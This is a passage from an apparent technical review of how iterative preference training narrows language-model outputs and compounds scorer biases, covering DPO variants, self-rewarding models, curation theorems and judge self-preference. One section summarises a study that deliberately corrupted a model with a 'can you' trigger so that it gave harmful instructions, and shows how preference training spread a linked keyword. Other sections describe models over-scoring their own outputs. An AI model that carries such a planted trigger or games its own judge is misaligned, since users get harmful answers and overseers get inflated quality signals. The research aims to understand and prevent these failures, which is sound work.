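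The chosen stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. After training, three models that had written 74 to 123 words per story wrote 11 to 14 fewer. Unlike this version, the original DivPO used shares of the score range and a task with a fixed number of words. Keeping the pairs with the largest entropy differences probably also increased the length gap.

Deshpande and colleagues proposed a different way to build the pairs. The model writes a story, then gets a second prompt asking for a completely different plot, characters and opening in the same number of words. The rewrite becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one if the pair passes four checks:

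- The rewrite scores at or above the median of all the original stories.
- It scores higher than its own original.
- It has higher entropy than its original.
- The two lengths differ by at most five words.

They again used 3,000 pairs. On the task of inventing people, Llama-3.1-8B then produced 69 different first names (up from 65), 42 cities (up from 33) and 49 occupations (up from 41) in 100 outputs. Their version of DivPO gave 61 first names, 31 cities and 39 occupations. For Olmo-2-7B, occupations rose from 52 to 61 but cities fell from 31 to 27. With only 100 outputs per model, most of these differences could be due to chance.

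Deshpande and colleagues mainly measured a story's diversity by the average difference in meaning among its words. This measure rose significantly for both models, but a model that wrote nearly the same imaginative story every time could still score well. The measure also favours long texts, and the trained models wrote longer stories (139 words instead of 123 for Llama) even though the training pairs were matched for length. To correct for this, the researchers ranked each story's word variety against that of other stories of the same length, and most of the gains remained. Four human judges also compared pairs of stories for diversity. They preferred the new method to DivPO in 52% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the judge, but two of them belonged to the research team.

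Quality changed little. The average ArmoRM score for stories fell from 0.1451 to 0.1405 for Llama and rose from 0.1435 to 0.1464 for Olmo-2-7B. Matching the lengths of the answers in each pair removes an obvious shortcut, but the trained generator's answers may still change in length.

### Which stage of training removes the variety

Preference training usually follows supervised training, in which the model imitates example answers, and often precedes reinforcement learning. To find where diversity is lost, Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models are made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's average embedding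 distance.

| Model line | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed much less variety than supervised training in both lines. The Think line lost most of its variety by imitating about 2.3 million reasoning examples from just two teacher models, which left little for DPO to remove. Supervised training for the Instruct line started from that narrowed model but used more sources, and it recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. DPO then removed much of what remained. DPO can therefore appear to remove little or much variety, depending on the model it starts from.

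DPO sometimes restored variety, slightly raising embedding distance on three mathematics and coding tasks in the Think line and on grade-school mathematics problems in the Instruct line. Reinforcement learning increased variety on most tasks in the Think line, but in the Instruct line it removed 37% of the base model's variety on those grade-school problems.

These figures come from one family of models, and the training data changed along with the method. The DPO pairs also came from a recipe called Delta Learning, not from the model's own best and worst answers. The study is good evidence that DPO isn't the only cause of narrow outputs, but it doesn't measure how much variety a best-versus-worst rule removes.

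The loss of variety also persists when the answer format changes. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 32 points on the harder tasks and the models regained almost no variety.

### When narrowing is harmless

When a question has one correct answer, training is supposed to remove the wrong ones. The base model solved 56% of the grade-school problems on a single attempt and the final Think model solved 93%, so some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers.

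Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety among all 16 answers with the variety among only the correct ones, to separate the removal of wrong answers from a real loss of alternatives. On IFEval, where many different answers can satisfy the instructions, 83% of the decline in variety was also present among correct answers. The figure was 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP (a set of short programming exercises) and under 10% for HumanEval, another programming test. The decline on HumanEval was mostly due to the removal of wrong answers, at least by this measure.

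The loss of diversity is harder to judge in creative writing. On story prompts, the effective number of stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but a judging model preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Each reader gets a better story, but readers who use the same prompt get similar ones. On questions about contested topics, the loss of diversity may also remove legitimate points of view, though embedding distance can't identify which ones.

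Even when a question has only one correct answer, variety is useful if the model makes several attempts. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy on the grade-school problems by 24 points for the base model and 0.4 points for the Think model. On TruthfulQA, this lowered accuracy for every model, because the most common answer was often the misconception the question was designed to test.

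A self-training loop depends on variety in the model's outputs for its next set of pairs. On HumanEval, the Think model solved more problems than the Instruct model with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%), but fewer with 16 attempts (95.7% against 98.2%). A selection rule can only choose a correct answer if at least one candidate is correct, so a model that does better with one attempt can still be a worse source of candidates.

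A very consistent generator may also produce no pair for some prompts. If it gives the same answer 90% of the time, all five candidates will be that answer on 59% of prompts, and those prompts drop out of the training data. A larger share of the remaining pairs will be labeled wrongly. With two candidates and the noisy scorer from the earlier example, halving the spread in quality without changing the noise raises the share of wrong labels from 25% to 35%.

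## How a small preference compounds over rounds

The retrained generator produces the candidates for the next round, so a change in its outputs also changes its next training data. If the scorer gives slightly higher scores to one style, each round could therefore push the generator further towards that style. This effect depends on several conditions, and common design choices remove some of them.

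### The argument and where it can fail

Take an attribute such as length, a bulleted format or a cheerful tone. The argument that the loop will amplify it has five premises:

1. Candidates for the same prompt differ in the attribute.
2. The scorer rates answers with the attribute higher than their quality warrants.
3. Selection turns that rating into a difference between the chosen and rejected answers.
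4. Training on the pairs makes the attribute more common in the generator's outputs.
5. The next round starts from the changed generator.

Premise 1 fails if the candidates don't vary in the trait the scorer prefers. A preference for English can't affect the selection when every candidate is in English. The prompt may also limit this variation, as when it asks for a one-line answer and so leaves little difference in length.

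Premise 2 fails if the scoring rule checks only whether a result is correct, or if the scoring errors are random. Many biases also have a natural limit. A scorer may rate a 300-word output above a 100-word one without rating a 3,000-word output above the 300-word one, and the drift then stops near the length that scores highest.

Premise 3 can hold to different degrees. More candidates make the pairs more one-sided, as in the earlier example of a length-biased scorer. If an attribute has little effect on the score, only slightly more than half of the pairs favor it. Developers can keep premise 3 from holding for a known attribute by pairing only answers that match on that attribute.

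Premise 4 can fail because the generator learns some other difference between the chosen and rejected answers, or because likelihood displacement moves probability to answers outside the pairs.

Premise 5 fails, at least in part, if every round restarts from the original model. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports two DPO experiments that restarted this way, each with a different trait, and neither trait grew stronger. Restarting may only weaken the link, because an earlier, biased model may still have written the training data.

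Even if all five premises hold, the drift may be too slow to matter.

### Two equally good styles

Suppose a generator can answer every prompt in style A or style B, and readers like both equally. Each candidate independently has a 30% chance of being in style A. The scorer always rates A above B.

The harshest version of the loop trains the generator only to imitate the best of five candidates. The best candidate uses A unless all five use B, so if p is A's current share, its next share is

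$$p' = 1-(1-p)^5$$

This takes A from 30% to 83% in one round and above 99.9% in two.

A milder version moves the generator to the KL-regularized optimum in each round. If A's reward is only 0.05 higher than B's and β = 0.1, the odds of A (its probability divided by B's) become exp(0.05/0.1), or about 1.65, times the reference model's odds, and A's share rises from 30% to 41%.

Whether the preference compounds depends on the reference model. If the developer resets the reference to the latest generator after each round, the odds grow by a factor of 1.65 each time. If the original model remains the reference, the second round repeats the same optimization as the first, so the odds don't grow any further.

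| Rounds completed | Imitating the best of five | KL-regularized, reference reset each round | KL-regularized, reference fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 83% | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 54% | 41% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 66% | 41% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 84% | 41% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 98% | 41% |

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, give the general form of a round with a reset reference. If the reward stays the same, k such rounds multiply together:

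$$\pi_{k+1} \propto \pi_k\, e^{r/\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_k \propto \pi_0\, e^{k r/\beta}$$

Ten rounds at β = 0.1 therefore end where a single round at β = 0.01 would. A developer who resets the reference each round can choose a β that keeps each round's change small and still end up far from the original model.

The odds of the preferred kind of output grow by the same factor each round, like savings at a fixed interest rate. The bias accumulates even though the scorer's preference is no stronger in round ten than in round one. That preference could grow only if the scorer changed along with the generator.

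### Which reference developers use

A method can sample new candidates each round and still keep the same reference. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) sorts preference methods by whether the reference stays fixed. The original DPO and IPO losses use a fixed reference, and an online version of IPO keeps it fixed while sampling new answers from the current generator. A related method, DNO, uses the current generator as the reference for each batch of updates.

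According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), developers who repeat DPO in rounds typically use the last generator as the next reference. If noisy preferences have distorted that generator, the distortion carries over into the next objective. Replacing the reference also erases the record of what the generator has already learned, so every pair starts the new round with a weight of 0.5, even the kinds of pairs it learned to separate several rounds ago.

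Resetting the reference model can improve performance, however. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reported that a model with an updated reference outperformed one with a fixed reference by a large margin, but the diversity of its solutions fell rapidly. The researchers therefore tried drawing 20 solutions per problem from the current model and 10 from the previous round's. Mathematics is a favourable case for resetting because software can often check the answers. With a biased scorer, resetting would also allow more drift.

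*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses repeated DPO at intermediate settings. One parameter controls how closely the reference follows the current generator, and another controls how much of the sampling comes from that generator. If preferences form a cycle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, some settings make the outputs oscillate indefinitely instead of settling on one winner, even though the preferences stay fixed.

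### How far real DPO departs from the example

The idealized round assumes a known reward advantage of 0.05. DPO on best-versus-worst pairs only approximates that round, because it estimates the advantage from how often A beats B. In the Bradley-Terry model, an advantage of 0.05 corresponds to a win rate of about 51%.

If A wins 55% of the pairs that contain both styles, the implied advantage is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. At β = 0.1, DPO's optimum multiplies the odds of A by 7.4, which would raise A from 30% to 76% in one round. Even a weak preference in the scorer can therefore have a large effect if training gets anywhere near this optimum.

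If A wins every mixed pair, as it does with this example's scorer, the labels are certain, so DPO's optimum contains no B even with a fixed reference. The table of rounds is a fair guide to how a fixed reference differs from a reset one when the scorer's preference is slight, but not to the numbers in a particular run.

### The shrinking supply of contrasts

A pair can teach the generator to prefer A only if one answer uses A and the other uses B. All N candidates use A with probability p^N and all use B with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that a prompt offers both styles is

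$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

The scorer in this example ranks every candidate in style A above every candidate in style B, so whenever the candidates include both styles, the best uses A and the worst uses B. The table shows how often that happens.

| Current share of A | 2 candidates | 5 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 83% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 18% | 41% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 2% | 5% | 47% |
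| 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 6% |

When A reaches 99%, few prompts with five candidates still produce a pair that favours A, but almost half of prompts with 64 candidates do.

This slows the drift but doesn't reverse it, because every remaining mixed pair favours A. As a rough model, suppose a round with a reset reference multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.5 × the share of mixed pairs). With five candidates, A then reaches 93% after ten rounds instead of 98%, and about 99% after fifty. B's share eventually falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds, whereas without this slowing it would shrink by nearly 40% each round.

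Some common practices weaken this limit on compounding. A filter that keeps the pairs with the widest score gaps tends to keep mixed pairs, because the scorer's preference for A widens the gap between A and B. If the developer then adds new prompts until the dataset reaches a fixed size, the number of mixed pairs may not fall.

### Theorems about curated outputs

The main theoretical results concern a simpler loop, in which a generator learns to imitate outputs that someone selected. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) uses image generators as its motivating example. These services often show a user four images, and the one the user picks can end up in the training data for later models.

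In their model, the generator produces K outputs and a person picks output x_k with probability

$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

which extends the Bradley-Terry model from two options to K. The next generator learns to reproduce the distribution of the picks. It never sees a rejected output as something to avoid, so the theorems concern curation and don't directly apply to DPO.

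Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average of e^r, a rescaled reward, by at least a certain amount:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_t[e^r] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^r]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here r_* is the highest reward the starting generator can reach, and Var_t is the variance in reward among the outputs of round t. The gain depends on how much the outputs differ in reward, much as the two-style loop depends on mixed pairs. As the number of rounds grows, the average reward approaches r_* and the variance approaches zero.

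The limiting generator produces only outputs with the maximum reward, in their original relative proportions. If A has the higher reward, B disappears, but the different ways of writing in style A keep their original ratios. For very large K, t rounds of curation give exactly the same generator as one KL-regularized round with β = 1/t, which is the same as the reset-reference result but uses only imitation.

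The theorems describe an infinite number of rounds, but a slight preference may take many rounds to dominate. With a reward advantage of 0.05, a person choosing between A and B picks A only 51% of the time. If the generator offers two outputs per prompt, one round raises A's share of outputs from 30% to 30.5%. Even as the number of outputs per prompt (K) grows very large, A needs about 95 rounds to reach 98%. Best-versus-worst selection is far more decisive, because a scorer that prefers A by any margin can choose it every time.

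The proofs also assume that the reward never changes, that the starting generator has some chance of producing outputs at or near the maximum reward, and that every new generator matches its training distribution perfectly. Real generators learn from limited samples and make mistakes, which can eliminate rare variants even within the winning style.

In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator on a selection of its own outputs. The original data came from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Each round, the generator produced 50,000 images and the researchers kept 2,500. When the reward used for selection was a classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator moved towards producing only airplanes over ten rounds.

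A second reward, the classifier's confidence in its top class, was more like an accidental scorer bias. No one intended it to favour any kind of picture, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became steadily more uneven. This is direct evidence that a seemingly neutral scorer can shift a generator's outputs, although this generator made images rather than text and learned by imitation.

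### Original data as an anchor

Mixing in data from outside the loop limits the drift. In the best-of-five example, let 30% of the training data in every round come from the original distribution, in which A has a 30% share. A's next share is then

$$p' = 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7\,\big(1-(1-p)^5\big)$$

A's share rises to 67% after one round and then settles near 79%. B's share falls from 70% to 21%, but not to zero, because the original data keeps supplying it. The next table gives the long-run share of A for other mixtures and for a weaker selection that multiplies the odds of A by 1.65 each round.

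| Original data in each round | Best of five, A always wins | Odds of A grow by 1.65 per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 93% | 83% |
| 30% | 79% | 57% |
| 50% | 65% | 42% |
| 80% | 43% | 33% |

A modest share of original data prevents either style from disappearing, but only a large share keeps the proportions close to where they started.

Ferbach and colleagues prove two general results for such mixtures. When the loop starts from the distribution that supplies the original data, the average of e^r stays above its starting value in every later round. If the original share exceeds (K − 1)/K, which is 80% for K = 5, the generator also stays within a fixed KL distance of where it started.

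Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend the model to people whose tastes differ. They prove that, above the same threshold, the loop converges to the same end point wherever it starts. They also show that with K = 5 and 90% original data, errors of up to 0.05 in each output's reward can shift the output distribution by at most 1.25 percentage points, however many rounds follow.

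Without original data, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can completely change the end point. In the two-style example, an advantage of 0.001 for A eventually gives all A, and the same advantage for B gives all B. But even with large K, A would take more than 4,700 rounds to reach 98%, so this instability is irrelevant to a developer who runs three rounds.

The 80% threshold is probably too cautious. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the loop converges below it for a finite number of candidates K, but in the best-of-five example any positive share of original data is enough for convergence. Their result for infinite K also allows any positive share, provided the starting generator sometimes produces outputs with the maximum reward. It would be strange if stability required ever more original data as K grew but hardly any when K was infinite.

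The CIFAR-10 experiments showed a similar pattern. With two thirds real images and one third selected ones, the class proportions stayed roughly even under the confidence reward, and the average reward rose and then levelled off. Keeping one image in 20 would correspond to a threshold at the 95th percentile.

Zhao and colleagues call their model "DPO-like" because mixing in reference data plays a role similar to that of the KL penalty. But reference data keeps supplying examples of the rare answer B in every round, whereas the reference model in DPO only affects the loss on the pairs in the dataset. If those pairs always favour A, DPO sets no comparable lower limit on B's probability.

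### Preferences that conflict or change

Selection usually reflects a mixture of good and bad judgment. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies the case where some of the people choosing outputs are malicious. It shows that the change in the average true reward depends on the covariance between the true reward and the reward the malicious users follow. The average true reward keeps growing if the two rewards tend to rise together, but it may not if they tend to move in opposite directions.

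The same reasoning applies to a scorer that combines sound judgment with a preference for style A. If style is unrelated to quality, their covariance is zero, and quality can still improve each round while style A becomes dominant. A rising quality score is therefore no evidence that the outputs are stable in other respects.

Wei and Zhang's experiments also show that random and systematic errors can have very different effects. They gave each CIFAR-10 class a reward from 1 to 10, with airplanes at the top, and flipped 20% of the preference labels before curation. When the flips were random, the generator still produced a reasonable share of the favoured classes, though the results varied between runs. When an algorithm chose which labels to flip, the generator ended up producing mostly the least favoured classes.

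The comparison of attack methods covered one round, after which the average reward was 6.36 without an attack and between 5.47 and 5.65 with one. An even mix of classes would average 5.5, so the attacks cancelled most or all of the round's gain.

Adding real images pulled the class proportions back towards the real data but didn't restore the users' preferences. Original data can only restore its own mixture of styles, including any bias it already had.

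The scorer's preferences may also change as the generator does. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users who gradually come to like whatever the generator shows them. Here the bias does strengthen itself, because more of A makes users prefer A more, which leads to still more of A. Without reference data, the model has an equilibrium for every possible output, in which the generator produces only that output and users' tastes match it. If one output starts with a large enough lead, the generator ends up producing only that output.

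The theorem applies only when one output already makes up more than three quarters of the total and users are already close to preferring it, so it doesn't prove the paper's claim that even a slight advantage leads to dominance. In an experiment, the generator went from about 10% airplanes to more than 95% in 20 rounds, and a run that began with users preferring cats moved towards cats. But the users' tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the generator's outputs each round, so the experiment mostly shows the effect of a strong, nearly fixed preference.

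Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the loop has only one equilibrium and reaches it from any start. How much is enough depends on how sharply users choose between outputs. At the sharpness used in the main experiment, the condition would be met only if fewer than one example in ten billion were curated. The experiment used 10% curated data, and both starting preferences still led to nearly even class proportions. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in the theorem are worst-case values.

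The composition of the reference data matters as well as the amount. One experiment aimed to keep four protected classes above 8% each. When reference data drawn evenly from all classes made up half of the training data, all four fell below 8% by round 20. A reference set weighted towards the protected classes kept them above 8% while making up only 33% of the training data, at a slightly higher collection cost.

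Adding a second selector doesn't necessarily preserve variety either. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which a developer filters the outputs and the public then filters them again. If both have the same favourites, all other outputs disappear exponentially fast. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones remain. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies several models that train on each other's outputs, so the people curating one model's data also influence the others. These results rely on the same idealized curation process and are better guides to what can happen than to how fast.

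### Drift, model collapse and over-optimization

Generators can also lose variety without any selection, through a form of model collapse in which finite samples and imperfect training gradually erase rare outputs. Suppose the two-style generator learns to reproduce 100 of its own answers each round, with no scorer. A's share will typically rise or fall by about 4.6 percentage points in the first round. Eventually one style will disappear by chance. A has a 30% chance of being the style that remains, whereas a scorer biased toward A makes that outcome likely.

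Ferbach and colleagues prove that when a model trains on a mix of real data and its own unselected outputs, the loop returns to the best available fit to the real data, provided it starts nearby and that fit is good enough for the share of generated data in the mix. When a scorer selects the outputs, the loop settles on a compromise between the original distribution and the scorer's preference instead of returning to the original distribution.

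When a model is over-optimized against a fixed scorer, its score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. This can happen in a single long training run. Drift, by contrast, doesn't have to reduce quality. In the two-style example, the generator goes from using style A in 30% of its answers to using it in nearly 100%, and each answer is as good as before.

These differences suggest two control experiments. The first replaces the scorer with random choice. If the outputs still narrow, the scorer isn't the only cause. The second runs one long round against the same scorer, with as much training as several short rounds. If the outputs change just as much, training the generator on its own new answers each round added little.

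## When the scorer shares the generator's biases

A fixed scorer pushes the generator in the same direction with the same strength every round. If the scorer comes from the generator, or learns from its answers, the push can change as the generator changes. The table lists four common arrangements, from the most independent scorer to the least.

| Scorer | What it has in common with the generator | Does it change between rounds? |
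|---|---|---|
| Frozen outside reward model | Little, apart from some overlap in training data | No |
| Reward model retrained on the generator's labelled answers | Any habit that tends to accompany the generator's better answers | Yes, whenever the developer retrains it |
| Judge from the same model family | Much of the training data and many habits of style | Only if the developer replaces it |
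| The generator itself | Everything | Yes, every round |

### A bias that accompanies quality

An independent scorer can amplify a bias that it doesn't share. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with a model that they had deliberately corrupted. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing the words "can you" in two ways: with accurate, safe answers that used the word "AI" often, and with answers that never used the word and told the user to do something harmful. The trained model mentioned "AI" in 42% of its answers to such prompts and 12% of its answers to others.

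The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a preference pair. When GPT-4.1 compared two answers with similar content, it picked the one without the keyword "AI" 79% of the time. Even so, the keyword appeared only in the chosen answer in 41.21% of the pairs and only in the rejected answer in 0.12%. When twenty paid participants picked the best and worst answers to 1,000 prompts, the two figures were similar, at 36.05% and 1.31%.

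Training on this data raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%, both with DPO and with PPO. GPT-4.1 also rated the answers higher than before. A preference label records which answer won but not why, and here the keyword predicted winning very well.

Hahm and colleagues also tested four outside reward models that had never seen this generator's answers. In pairs with similar content, these models scored the version with the keyword higher only 13% to 30% of the time. But when they picked the best of up to 16 answers from the corrupted generator, the keyword became more common with more candidates, because the answers containing it really were better. One of the models, Skywork-Reward, gave answers with the keyword an average score of −6.3 and answers without it −37.4. An outside scorer therefore protects against biases that a scorer shares with the generator, but not against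 bad habits that appear mainly in the generator's good answers.

Even a weak link between the keyword and quality is enough to raise the keyword's share, but there has to be some link. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better than the others, picking the best of 16 raised the keyword's share from 11% to 33%. When answers with and without it were about equally good, the share didn't rise, and the keyword lost more often than it won in the preference pairs (9.21% against 5.74%).

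The trigger phrase wasn't necessary either. In a version trained without it, the keyword appeared in 45% of single answers, 82% of best-of-four picks and 97% of best-of-16 picks. If an answer with the keyword had won whenever at least one of the four contained it, the best-of-four figure would have been 91%.

This experiment shows what can happen under rather extreme conditions, since few real models give harmful orders in half their answers. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the effect arises in ordinary training. A milder version seems likely with habits of style. For example, a model might add a closing disclaimer mostly when it has answered carefully. Training on best-versus-worst pairs would then teach it to add the disclaimer everywhere, even though the scoring criteria didn't include it.

 

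### Five rounds of retraining the reward model

Developers often retrain the reward model on new answers so that it can judge the generator's current output. Hahm and colleagues tested whether this removes the bias. In each round, the best model so far answered 2,560 new prompts four times each, and GPT-4.1 ranked the answers. The researchers added the resulting pairs to the old ones, trained a new reward model on all of them, and ran reinforcement learning again from the initial generator.

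| Round | Keyword only in the chosen answer | In both answers | In neither | Only in the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.21% | 3.12% | 55.55% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 28.52% | 34.38% | 37.03% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 22.48% | 49.69% | 27.77% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 18.32% | 59.41% | 22.22% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 16.88% | 64.52% | 18.56% | 0.04% |

The keyword spread about as fast in rounds 2 and 3 as in round 1, more slowly in round 4, and much more slowly in round 5. By then both answers in most pairs contained "AI", so the word no longer helped to tell them apart, much as mixed pairs ran out in the two-style example. But quality, measured by win rate, also improved more slowly in round 5.

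Measured in pairs rather than percentages, the retraining corrected little. The dataset grew from 5,120 pairs to 15,360. Pairs with the keyword only in the chosen answer rose from about 2,110 to about 2,590, while those with the keyword only in the rejected answer stayed at about six. Retraining reduced the share of pairs favouring the keyword but added practically none against it.

Every round restarted from the initial generator, so the experiment tracks only the reward model's bias. If each round had continued training the latest generator, that generator would already have been putting the keyword in nearly every answer at the start of round 2.

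Reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features had a similar trade-off. InfoRM and RRM held the keyword's share to at most 59% and 67%, respectively, but the generators trained with them beat the initial one only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third, WARM, the share reached 100% and the win rate passed 90%.

A reward model can also pass a bias to a different generator. Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on the corrupted generator's pairs, then used those reward models to train two ordinary small models. The keyword's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Both increases were far smaller than the original one, which suggests that most of the original amplification came from the generator's own link between keyword and quality.

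### Self-Rewarding Language Models

The least independent scorer is the generator itself. Yuan and colleagues established this approach in 2024, hoping that as a model got better at answering, it would also get better at judging, and so escape the limits of a frozen reward model. They used Llama 2 70B, a large open model at the time, and proceeded as follows.

1. Fine-tune the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer.
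2. Have a separate, fixed model write new prompts.
3. Have the generator write four candidates for each prompt, grade each one three times, and average the grades.
4. Apply the best-versus-worst rule, drop ties, train with DPO, and repeat from step 2.

The judging prompt gives up to five points, one for each level the answer reaches. An answer earns the first point for being relevant, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering its basic elements usefully. It earns the fourth for being clear, well organized and written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth for being expert and tailored to the user. Before the model had seen any grading examples, its grades agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with a multiple-choice version. The second figure is below the 50% expected from random guessing, presumably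 because ties counted as errors.

The first DPO round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench | Judging accuracy | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 9.94% | 6.78 | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one DPO round | 15.38% | 7.01 | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two DPO rounds | 20.44% | 7.25 | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, but the answers became 2.3 times as long, and the win rates are not corrected for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed. They also judged the later models better in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, which is some evidence of a real improvement, though human readers can favour long answers too. Scores on several knowledge and reasoning tests fell slightly. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics, for example, dropped from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two DPO rounds.

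Judging accuracy rose by 3 points over those rounds, compared with 13.6 points from adding the grading examples in step 1. The test used answers that people had written and ranked, so it couldn't detect a growing preference for the model's own style.

The loop also relied on an outside model, Claude 2, to compare successive versions during training and decide when to stop. Training only on the highest-graded answers, without rejected ones, didn't help.

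Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off in realistic settings. They called their results preliminary because they had run only three iterations, including the supervised one, in a single setting. One later explanation for such a plateau, from *Temporal Self-Rewarding* (2025), is that the chosen and rejected answers become more alike, which leaves less for DPO to learn from.

### Self-preference

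A model that grades its own answers may also grade them too generously. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured this in six language models without training any of them. Each model wrote an answer, then criticized and revised it for up to ten steps, keeping a revision only if it scored the new text higher than the old. The researchers defined self-bias as the model's score minus the true score, averaged over examples.

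One test used translations from Yoruba into English, scored from −25 to 0. A graduate student rated 50 translations per model before the first revision and after the tenth:

| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |

The human ratings showed no measurable improvement in any of the three models. In one example, the correct translation described mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4's translation described non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes. Two revisions changed "at this point" to "currently" and then "presently" but didn't fix the mistake. The human score went from −11 to −12 and back to −11, while GPT-4's score for its own translation went from −11 to −10 and then to a perfect 0.

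Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics and in a task where the model had to write a text using about 30 given concepts. A simple rule checked whether every concept appeared, so the result doesn't depend on one person's ratings.

Part of this growth would occur without any self-preference, because a model that keeps a revision only when its score goes up will keep many whose scores went up by mistake. The definition also doesn't distinguish a model that favours its own text from one that is lenient towards all text. Distinguishing them would require the models to grade other models' answers too. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the effects may differ in size for current judges.

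Leniency towards the generator's own work doesn't affect preference pairs if it raises every score equally, because the generator writes all the candidates for a prompt and their ranking stays the same. Self-preference matters if some candidates get a larger bonus than others, most plausibly those most typical of the generator. Xu and colleagues suggest that models may favour text that mirrors their style, and that this could reduce diversity.

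A judge from the same family as the generator could have a weaker form of this preference. So could a judge that wrote the generator's earlier training examples, as gpt-oss-120b did for LLM-jp-4. If such a judge favours its own style, it gives the generator's outputs higher scores when they resemble its own. Unlike the generator's own judgement, that preference stays the same from round to round.

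### How a shared preference accelerates

Suppose the scorer adds a bonus of γ times the log-probability that the current generator assigns to an answer. For equally good answers, a KL-regularized round in which the reference is the latest generator then gives

$$\pi_{k+1} \;\propto\; \pi_k \exp\!\left(\frac{\gamma \log \pi_k}{\beta}\right) = \pi_k^{\,1+\gamma/\beta}$$

When the scorer shares the generator's biases, each round multiplies the log-odds between two answers by 1 + γ/β. A fixed scorer only adds a constant each round. In the next table, two equally good answers start at 60% and 40%, and γ/β is 0.5. The fixed scorer's constant equals the increase that the shared-bias scorer produces in the first round.

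| Rounds completed | Leading answer, scorer changes with the generator | Leading answer, fixed scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 71% | 69% |
| 3 | 80% | 73% |
| 5 | 96% | 81% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 92% |

The two columns barely differ for two rounds, so a short experiment could easily miss the acceleration. With the changing scorer, the direction also depends on the starting share. If the first answer had started at 40%, the changing scorer would have driven it towards zero, while the fixed scorer would still have favoured it. Keeping the original model as the reference stops the acceleration in this example, and the leading answer settles at 69%.

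No one knows how large γ is for a real judge, and a judging prompt focused on relevance and clarity may keep it small. The example shows only that a shared bias, unlike a fixed bias, can strengthen itself.

### Why agreement helps with noise

Several remedies compare two scoring signals and treat a label as reliable when the two agree. Suppose each signal ranks 70% of pairs correctly and their errors are independent. They agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs, and on those pairs the label is right 84% of the time. If both signals instead make exactly the same errors, they agree on every pair and the label is still right only 70% of the time. Checking for agreement therefore doesn't filter out errors the signals share, and signals from the same model are likely to share many.

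### CREAM

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares how two successive versions of the generator rank answers. The models had about 7 billion parameters and graded poorly when given a judging prompt, so the method instead scores an answer by its log-ratio, with the initial model as the reference.

1. The generator writes five candidates per prompt.
2. The current version ranks them by log-ratio.
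3. The previous version ranks the same candidates in the same way.
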